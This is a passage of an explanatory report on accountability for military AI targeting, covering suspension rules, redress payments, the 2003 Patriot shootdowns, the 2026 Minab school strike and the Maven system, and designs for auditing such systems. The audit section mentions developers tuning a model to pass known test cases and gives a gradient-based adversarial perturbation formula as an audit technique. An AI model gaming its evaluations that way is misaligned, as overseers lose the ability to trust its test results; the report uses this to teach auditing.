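A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would make a smaller change by directing the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that supports target development and recommends attacks, which Directive 3000.09 covers only in part. But as Hudson points out, the bill would not automatically suspend a system after a disaster or guarantee a public answer.

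Hudson leaves open several details that a stop rule would need, including who decides what counts as grave, credible and comparable. If the command that carried out the strike decides, an automatic suspension gives it one more reason to reject a report of harm. If any public allegation is enough to trigger a suspension, an enemy could invent one to switch off a useful system. An outside panel with access to the strike logs could avoid both problems if it could reach a first decision within days.

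The rule might also suspend the wrong thing. The US government has not disclosed what part AI played at Minab. If a suspension removed the targeting software but left planners working by hand from the same outdated database, they could repeat the mistake. The suspension should therefore cover the suspect data as well as the software.

#### Can a pause cost lives?

Military objections to an automatic pause are strongest for defensive systems. If a ship's automatic guns wrongly fire on a civilian aircraft and the navy then switches off such guns across the fleet, the next missile fired at a ship may kill its crew. Under Directive 3000.09, minimising failures likewise does not mean never engaging targets. Pausing attacks can also do harm, because enemy forces may regroup or move their launchers, and staff who return to slower methods may make more mistakes per strike.

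Hudson limits suspension to "comparable missions", so a force could suspend software that nominates people for attack while keeping its missile defences on. For defensive systems, the force could require an operator's approval before firing on slow or distant aircraft and keep the automatic mode for incoming missiles.

Whether pausing an AI system used in attack leads to more civilian deaths depends on how many strikes the pause prevents. If the force in the earlier example, which tripled its strikes with AI, went back to the old method, its error rate would rise from 2% to 3%, but its wrongful strikes would fall from 60 to 30. It would also make 1,970 fewer correct strikes, which might matter a great deal in a desperate defence but much less in a campaign of choice. Shabibi found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, so that case does not support the claim that pausing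 such systems endangers civilians.

Slowing down may cause a force to lose the initiative. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) replies that a force that chooses to shorten the time for checking targets cannot use that choice to excuse missed precautions. This is persuasive about the law, but it does not show that a force loses nothing by slowing down. The force would lose less if its staff regularly practised working without the software.

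### How aviation handles the same problem

Aviation authorities routinely ground a whole type of aircraft after an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order action without proving who was at fault when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to software, since every copy of a model is identical.

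Warning users about a fault may not prevent another accident if the system stays in use, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, faulty data from one sensor led automated software to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. Less than five months later, the same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and regulators had required new pilot training.

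Armed forces also ground useful aircraft. After a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023, the US military grounded its V-22 Osprey fleet for three months. It then let the aircraft fly again with restrictions, before engineers had fully explained why a part of the crashed aircraft had failed.

The comparison with grounding aircraft has limits. A crash is hard to miss, and investigators usually recover the flight recorders, whereas a force may record a wrongful strike as a success. Grounding an aircraft also protects its crew and passengers, but the people protected by suspending a targeting system are often foreigners with no vote and no contact with the force, so commanders feel less pressure to suspend it.

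### Redress for the people harmed

Corrective steps can also include redress for the tanker driver's family, which repairing the system does not provide. Redress can start with the force acknowledging that it killed the driver and that he was a civilian, and explaining how the mistake happened. A full explanation would include any part AI played, because relatives have no other way to find out.

Many payments are voluntary. The United States calls them *ex gratia* or condolence payments, and they do not admit legal liability. In a 2007 report, the GAO found that the Pentagon had paid about $31 million to Iraqi and Afghan civilians for deaths, injuries and damage in fiscal years 2003 to 2006. The amounts vary enormously between cases, none of which involved modern AI:

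| Case | Payment or offer |
|---|---|
| Deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003–06 | Usually up to $2,500 per death |
| US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury |
| Coalition strike on the Razzo family homes in Mosul, 2015 | US offer of $15,000; later a Dutch payment of reportedly about €1 million |
| US shooting down of an Iranian airliner, 1988 | $300,000 for each wage earner, $150,000 for each other Iranian victim |

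The Mosul case shows that the size of a payment depends little on the harm. Planners mistook two homes for an Islamic State site, and the strike killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Razzo refused the American offer. The Netherlands, whose aircraft had carried out the strike, paid him in 2020 after years of press coverage. In the airliner case, Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. A farmer without press coverage or a government's support is much less likely to receive a large payment.

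Payments can also stop almost entirely. Congress made $3 million available for them in 2020, but the Pentagon reported making none that year, so a lack of money was evidently not the obstacle. Paying for all 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon has accepted from the 2025 Yemen campaign would cost $918,000 at the Kunduz rate. Before a claimant can be paid, the force must accept that it caused the harm, and the US military rejected the claim of Barakat, the farm worker who lost an arm at Barisha.

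Reparation differs from a voluntary payment because a state owes it for breaking international law. In 2022, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during a war that began in 1998. A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful, so many families harmed by a targeting error can hope only for a voluntary payment.

Taddeo and Blanchard treat redress as a duty of the institution. In their view, it discharges a defence organisation's accountability for its personnel's decisions, but does not override the moral praise or blame that individuals deserve. If an analyst approved the strike on the tanker without looking at the footage, paying the driver's family does not excuse the analyst. The force can also owe the family redress even if everyone involved took proper care.

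## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab school strike of 2026 show?

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Patriot applied fixed, programmed criteria and did not use modern machine learning. Maven, the system American planners used for Iran, combines computer vision with newer tools, including a language model. In both cases, someone had noticed an underlying fault before anyone died.

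### How a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado

The Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent a query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

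A board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry, lists the target profile as one of eight contributory factors. Engineers had based the software's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado on a normal descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The software worked as specified, but the specification was wrong for the place where the army used it.

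The rules of engagement and the training did not make up for this. Press coverage, including The Register (2004), pointed to inexperienced troops, but the board considered the crew fully trained. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

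The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon fired by itself. The crew also lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because of the poor connection.

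The remaining factors concerned the aircraft, route planning and written guidance. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The crew could use the procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF only if they knew theirs was broken. Planners had set the return routes without considering where the Patriots were, and the written guidance on flying without IFF was misleading.

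### A second aircraft, ten days later

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but it classified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. Narrowing only the criteria the Tornado had met would therefore not have saved White. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

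The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had a task force study Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success: the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. The task force attributed the attacks on friendly forces to three main shortfalls:

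- The encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.
- Air-defence systems did not share and match their information well, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the sky was full of friendly aircraft instead.

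Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period when Patriots engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. This is the same problem of rare targets as in the vehicle detector example. The task force's summary describes 11 engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so about 18% of them were errors, even though Patriots shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The rate per sortie also understates the danger to aircraft that flew close to a battery, because many sorties presumably did not.

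#### What changed and what was published

The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The senior commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and that a cockpit warning should come on for every type of IFF failure. The ministry said in May 2004 that the armed forces were carrying out the recommendations.

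The American task force recommended repairing the IFF, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also supported a gradual move to a better-connected successor system by about 2015. Neither public document shows how fully the US Army adopted these recommendations. Any steps the army took in the ten days after the Tornado's loss did not prevent White's death.

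The public received only summaries. The British government published its six-page document 14 months after the shootdown, when the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. The American task force finished its work in June 2004 and released a short summary dated January 2005, but its full report is classified. The summary contains no separate account of White's death, and it says investigators often lacked the data to determine exactly what had failed. The British document, however, is detailed enough for an outsider to trace the error from the software's criteria to the decision to fire.

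### What is established about Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard navy compound and had once been part of it. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall built in 2015 separated the two.

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Staff at the school then began calling parents to collect their children. Many bereaved parents told journalists they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, but a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes.

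Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers hit the school with highly accurate guided weapons that had not malfunctioned, which suggests that the error was in the choice of target. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing US military investigation had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school, which may have resulted from outdated targeting data. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame.

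The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Associated Press (2026), citing an anonymous US official, reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck.

#### How many people died

Early death tolls differed widely, partly because about 40% of the bodies could not at first be identified. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, used a figure of at least 175, which was common in American accounts that spring. Later counts came closer together:

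| Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early reports | 168 | – |
| Crootof, April | at least 175 | – |
| Local Iranian prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |
| UN mission, by October | 157 | – |

The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old foetus. Airwars (2026) accepts names from a government list only if other sources support them. It first matched 152 deaths and later raised its minimum to 157, all identified by name. Another victim, known only by profession, may already be on the list by name. The Iranian authorities lowered their figure after DNA tests, which makes deliberate inflation less likely. The scale of the harm is no longer seriously in dispute.

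### What the unreleased inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public explanation of the error comes from anonymous officials. Two sets of reports by the news agency Bloomberg contain most of the detail.

The earlier set dates from June. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026) summarised it on 27 June for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a fuller account, based on the version in the Los Angeles Times. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

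In September, Bloomberg repeated the story of the note and added more about the days before the war. The most detailed summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, so its commentary should be kept separate from what it attributes to Bloomberg. It says officials involved in the inquiry described three failures that reinforced each other: outdated intelligence, the cuts to civilian harm staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. No civilian harm official had reviewed the site. Late in February, staff received an order for an extensive assault and used Maven to do in minutes what had previously taken hours. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

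The age of the images may not be enough to explain the Minab strike. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the planners used images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But according to Erfan, a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the planners' images should have shown a school, and either nobody looked at them closely or the planners trusted the database label over what they saw.

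Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might also have caught the mistake, but it is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether they were vetted.

### What part did AI play?

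According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield during the campaign. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to carry out the attack.

Reports disagree about what Maven did at Minab. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide. Both accounts can be true, because commanders can still make the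 decision after a decision-support system recommends a target. David Petraeus, a retired general giving an outsider's opinion, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the military never asked for a function that checks the age of intelligence, Maven may have worked exactly as specified. Staff could still have used it wrongly, because people who expect a warning that the system cannot give will take the lack of one as confirmation that the intelligence is current. Responsibility for that mistaken expectation could lie with the company's training, the military's instructions or both.

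Blaming people and blaming over-reliance on AI are therefore less opposed than the headlines suggest. No public evidence shows that a model mistook the school for a barracks. The reports describe a false entry that already existed, a process that moved too fast for people to question it, and a tool that some of them relied on to check it. Crootof's argument that the Pentagon should take the blame for a preventable mistake fits this account well, but it would fit less well if the inquiry showed that Maven had ranked the site higher based on its own evidence.

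After the 2024 strikes in Iraq, a spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If its records for Iran are no better, investigators may be able to trace the false entry but not determine how Maven handled it.

### The inquiries and the changes that followed

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July, it had released nothing, and members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the attack. The delay matters beyond Minab because the review could reveal other false entries that planners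 are still using. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article on the Iran war.

A UN mission cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, though this is an investigative finding and not a conviction. The legal dispute is largely about the duty of precaution. The 2019 note and the visible playground suggest that a check could have revealed the school, which counts against the United States on that point. It is harder to judge whether any individual was reckless without knowing who saw what.

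Central Command began making corrections before the report appeared. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information about civilian activity, and stricter procedures require them to review and update planned targets before a strike.

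The changes address the failure that staff described, and they show that it was technically possible to add the checks within months. They do not prove that the earlier version was defective, since a supplier can add a useful function that nobody had ordered before. There is no published figure for how many false entries the new checks catch, or how many correct ones they flag by mistake. If the checks miss a school, analysts may trust the result more than before, because the software is now supposed to warn them.

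Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so after a warning someone also has to change the original entry in a different system.

The families have received neither a public explanation nor the formal admission that would have to come before any condolence payment.

### Where each process broke down

| Step | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault beforehand | Exercises showed that the encrypted IFF worked badly | An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 |
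| Acting on the warning | Nobody produced a lasting fix | The note did not reach the target database |
| Catching the error before the attack | The crew had a minute and little outside information | Reviews left the false entry in place |
| Learning of the harm | Almost at once | Reportedly within hours |
| Assessing it | Public summaries after 14 and 22 months | No public findings after nine months |
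| Correcting the cause | A second aircraft lost within ten days; wider reforms recommended later | New software checks and procedures; false data still needs separate correction |

In both cases, the military learned of the harm unusually quickly. The Tornado belonged to an ally, which knew the aircraft was missing and had its flight recorder, and the school strike was reported around the world. A strike that killed one family in a remote house might not have led to an inquiry or any change to Maven.

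In both cases, one part of the organisation knew about a fault beforehand, but nobody fixed it. The cases differed afterwards. Britain had lost two airmen to an ally's weapon, so it had a strong interest in finding the cause, and its board worked separately from the American investigators while sharing evidence with them. The people killed at Minab were foreigners in an enemy country, and the Pentagon controls both the evidence and the decision to publish.

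### What could an audit have found beforehand?

An audit before the event would have had to find the weakness without knowing which aircraft or building it would affect. Some of the faults were well within reach:

| Fault | Could an earlier audit have found it? |
|---|---|
| Patriot criteria too broad for Iraq | Yes, by running normal friendly flights through the software |
| Unreliable encrypted IFF | Yes, and the military already knew |
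| Missing codes and radio equipment | Only by inspecting the battery after it had deployed |
| Power fault in one Tornado | Probably not, but an audit could have found that the cockpit warning did not cover it |
| Return routes that ignored the Patriots | Yes, if the auditors could examine air and land forces together |
| Unconnected intelligence databases | Yes, by following a correction from one system to the next |
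| False entry for the school | By luck in a small sample, or by a search for old entries |
| Staff expecting Maven to flag old data | Yes, by planting outdated entries in an exercise |
| Optional target vetting | Yes, from the written procedures |
| Rush before the war | No, though an exercise at wartime speed could have shown its effects |

Ordinary trials would have been a poor way to find the Patriot problem. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights without a false engagement to rule out a rate of one in 20,500. Examining the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets would have been much quicker. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to its base, so an auditor who ran that approach through the software, with the IFF switched off, would probably have seen it labelled as a missile. The auditor would have needed only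 one test, but would have had to think of combining the Patriot's rules with another service's flight procedures.

For Minab, suppose that a target database contains 10,000 entries, 200 of which are out of date. A random sample of 300 would include any particular school only 3% of the time. But it would contain about six outdated entries on average, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^300 ≈ 0.998.

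The sample would almost certainly show that the database had a problem, but it would probably not include the school. To find the school, auditors would have to search every entry, for instance by listing all targets whose images are more than two years old or by comparing their locations with a public map. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the entries with services such as Google Maps and having a person examine each mismatch. This comparison would work only for buildings that the map labels correctly.

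These findings look more obvious in hindsight than they would have at the time. An auditor in 2025 might have listed hundreds of weaknesses in American targeting with no way to tell which one would lead to the deaths of children in Minab. Outdated data was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old.

In 2020, a year after the analyst wrote the note about the school, auditors at the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database behind the Minab strike. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Pentagon was already planning an automated replacement, but that project was years behind schedule when the war began.

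## What does an audit of a military AI system examine?

Auditors check a system, and the organisation that uses it, against criteria stated in advance. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote an engineering standard that calls an audit "an independent evaluation of conformance" to rules, plans and specifications. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, adds that, besides measuring performance, an audit requires the organisation to answer for the results or act on them.

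Armed forces already test, investigate and legally review their systems. An audit differs from these in several ways:

| | Compared with | Main evidence | Usually done by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A specification or known correct answers | The system's outputs in chosen conditions | The developer or the force | Scores and a list of faults |
| Investigation | Often nothing fixed beforehand | Records and witnesses of one event | The force involved | An account of what happened and why |
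| Legal review | Treaties and customary law | Design documents and test data | The state's own lawyers | A legal opinion, often secret |
| Independent audit | Criteria that the auditors state, such as laws, contracts or principles | Samples of records, interviews and repeated tests | People who neither built, bought nor command the system | A finding on each criterion, with recommendations |

An auditor checks whether the army and its supplier did what they were supposed to do. If a module labelled a civilian lorry as military, an auditor would check whether anyone had tested the module on lorries and whether analysts look at the footage before they approve a label. A tester would count how often the module makes such mistakes, an investigator would find out what happened to that lorry, and a lawyer would consider whether the army may use the module at all.

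*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives auditors of AI companies two jobs: checking whether a company's claims are true, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. A product can pass the first check but fail the second. The vehicle module described earlier was 99% accurate, as claimed, but half its alarms were false.

An audit with weak criteria can do harm by lending credibility to a system that does not work properly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* calls this "audit washing". It cites research on a New York City law that requires audits of hiring software. The research found that an audit could satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. Likewise, auditors who check a weapon only against a faulty target profile will pass the weapon.

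### Three designs for an audit

#### Ethics-based auditing

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) describe a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with stated principles or norms. They had mostly civilian software in mind, such as programs that help choose job applicants or approve loans. One of the four, Mariarosaria Taddeo, recommended the method for autonomous weapons a year later with Alexander Blanchard.

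The "entity" can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system, so auditors can examine the habits of a targeting staff as well as its software. Mökander and colleagues point out that most serious accidents with such systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles were a flaw in its requirements.

The authors combine three types of audit. In a functionality audit, auditors examine the reasons behind the system's decisions. In a code audit they review the source code, and in an impact audit they study how severe and how common the effects of its outputs are. The existing procedures that they reviewed follow roughly eight steps:

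1. Describe the system's purpose.
2. Define the standards for judging it.
3. Disclose the process, including the data and everyone involved.
4. Assess the effects on people and their surroundings.
5. Judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is.
7. Document the results.
8. Repeat the evaluation periodically.

Managers remain responsible for the system throughout. The auditor checks their claims and makes sure the records could be used to answer later questions from the authorities or people affected. Mökander and colleagues want auditors and system owners to work together continuously, but propose that both should lose their licences if the system fails, because working together could make auditors too lenient.

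Mökander and colleagues' design leaves legal compliance aside and covers what an organisation ought to do beyond it. It also lets the organisation choose its own principles, as long as these are coherent and justifiable. An armed force would therefore need an audit against the law of war as well. Auditors can expose conflicts between principles but cannot settle them, for instance when a faster response protects soldiers but leaves less time to check for civilians.

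#### The internal audit

Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, designed an audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product's launch. It has five stages, shown here with the vehicle module as an example:

1. Scoping. Auditors review the product's purpose and the principles it should meet, and assess whom it might harm. They might ask whether the army will use the labels to find convoys or to choose targets.
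2. Mapping. They list everyone involved, interview engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a systematic list of what could go wrong. One entry might be "labels ambulance as troop carrier".
3. Collecting artefacts. They gather the documents that developers should have produced, including a datasheet on the origin of the training images and a "model card" that states the model's intended uses and measured performance. A missing document may itself reveal a problem.
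4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks on the list, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles, agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers, and write a report.

This audit can end with a decision not to launch. Raji and colleagues apply it to two imaginary products. They conclude that a smile detector for photo booths could go ahead after changes such as training on more varied faces, but a tool to screen families for child abuse might have to be delayed or cancelled.

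Internal auditors can see more than outsiders usually can, and they can act before anyone comes to harm. But they share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, so their audits are not independent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that organisations rarely share the results with outsiders, so outsiders put little trust in them. External audits are more credible, but if they come after a system is in use, the harm may already have spread. The two can support each other, because the documents from an internal audit give external auditors something to check.

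#### Assessments, audit trails and adherence

Falco, Shneiderman and 18 colleagues from government, industry and academia propose the third design in *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021). They argue that general principles for automated systems are often too costly and cumbersome to implement and enforce, and that independent audits would be more practical. Their scheme has three elements: risk assessments before use, audit trails during operation, and adherence to the jurisdiction's requirements.

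Auditors of a military AI system could first check whether engineers rated the system's hazards and whether an official with the right authority accepted the remaining risk. They could then pick past engagements at random and try to reconstruct each one from the logs. Finally, they could compare the force's practice with the law of war and national rules such as Directive 3000.09.

Each element gives auditors something definite to look for. But following the rules means little if they are as vague as the directive is about reliability, because an auditor could then confirm only that testing took place.

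### What different kinds of access reveal

What auditors can find depends on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish "black-box" access, in which auditors only supply inputs and observe outputs, from "white-box" access to the model's inner workings. They call access to training data, documents and internal test results "outside-the-box". In military use, logs and staff interviews are just as important, since many errors arise from how people use the software.

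| Access | What auditors could learn about a vehicle module | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often it mislabels vehicles in the auditors' own images | Failures they did not think to try; the cause of a failure |
| Model | Which features of an image produce a label, and which small changes reverse it | Whether the army uses it as approved |
| Training data and documents | That few training images show towns; which tests the supplier left out | What analysts do with the labels |
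| Logs and staff | How long analysts look at each proposal, and whether they know the module's limits | Events that nobody recorded or that staff conceal |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited. Outputs alone would have been enough to expose the Patriot's mislabelling of the Tornado.

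However, outputs can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule out others. Casper and colleagues warn that they can also mislead auditors, because a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw. Mökander and colleagues recall that Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust during emissions tests. Auditors should therefore keep their test images secret.

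Access to the model makes it much easier to search for weaknesses. Suppose the module gives each grey image of 100 × 100 pixels a score for how military the vehicle looks. An auditor who can see only the scores could change one pixel at a time to learn its effect, which would take 10,000 trials for one image. With the model's weights, the auditor can calculate the effect of every pixel at once. Mathematicians call this set of effects the gradient. The simplest attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

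*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*s*(*x*)),

where *x* is the image, *s* is the score, ∇*s* is its gradient and *ε* is the size of the change. If a tiny *ε* turns a bus into a "missile launcher", the module is fragile. The auditor would still have to find out whether an enemy could produce the same effect with paint or netting.

If a supplier refuses to share its model, auditors may be able to negotiate for more data or computing power instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes working out an "exchange rate" between access to the model, data and computing power. More footage and computing time might partly make up for not seeing the model's weights, but they would not show whether an analyst had read the intelligence behind a target.

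The module is also only one part of a larger system. One company may supply the module, another the map display, and the army the target database. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that no single actor fully sees how a complex AI system behaves, because internal teams know the technology best but outside researchers and users may observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole systems, found that only a quarter of them discussed explicit vendor involvement. An auditor who examined only the Maven software before the Minab strike would have missed the false entry in the military's database.

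#### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies:

- At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months mainly testing outputs, and largely take the company's word for the rest. They can find obvious faults. The authors estimate a cost of $300,000 to $600,000.
- At level 2, they spend months repeating some internal tests, interviewing staff and reading samples of logs and incident records. They can detect negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but they assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. This might cost $1 million or more.
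- Levels 3 and 4 involve continuous access, increasingly designed to expose deliberate deception, for several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the authors judged that neither was feasible yet.

These estimates are very uncertain, and secrecy would probably make military audits more expensive. Still, the levels help readers interpret a report. For example, an auditor at level 1 could say little about whether analysts follow their procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also explains that auditors without a minimum of access can offer only limited assurance, so auditors should always state in their report what they could see.

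Secrecy need not rule out deep access. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's site or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities. But access doesn't help if the records don't exist, and Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

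### A sample audit

In this invented example, an army uses a module to label vehicles in drone footage and has approved it for open country and towns. Analysts decide which labels to act on. An independent audit body sets four criteria, all taken from the army's own contract and rules.

| Criterion | Records requested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The module wrongly flags at most 1% of civilian vehicles in each type of area | The supplier's test images and results; a list of the training data | Run it on new images of 1,500 civilian vehicles in open country and 1,500 in towns | 12 false alarms in open country (0.8%), 48 in towns (3.2%) |
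| Analysts view the footage before approving a label | Six months of logs; training manuals | Check 300 random approvals; interview 12 analysts | Analysts had not opened the footage in 171 cases (57%) |
| Staff can reconstruct every decision | Logs; a history of model versions | Trace 50 approvals back to the original footage | 44 traced; the other 6 lacked the model version |
| The army tests every update before use | Update records; test reports | Compare the dates | 2 of 5 updates went into use without a test |

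The first part of the report might read as follows:

- Finding: In towns, the module wrongly flagged 3.2% of civilian vehicles, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The limit is 1%.
- Cause: The supplier reported 47 false alarms among 5,000 civilian vehicles, or 0.94%. But 4,700 of those vehicles were in open country. Among the 300 in towns there were 10 false alarms, or 3.3%. The army saw only the combined figure.
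- Effect: If one vehicle in a hundred is military and the module detects 95% of those, about three in four of its alarms in towns will be false. The army cannot count on analysts to catch them, because they approved most of the sampled labels without opening the footage.
- Recommendation: The army should stop acting on the module's labels in towns. It should resume only after the supplier has retrained the module and the army's test office has run it on 1,500 new images of civilian vehicles in towns, with no more than 8 false alarms.
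- Deadline: The commander of the drone unit should confirm the suspension within 48 hours. The test office should report within 90 days, and the auditors will check another 300 approvals after six months.

The limit of 8 comes from a calculation like the rule of three. If the true rate were 1%, testers would expect 15 false alarms among 1,500 vehicles and would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 8 or fewer. If they did see 8 or fewer, they could therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

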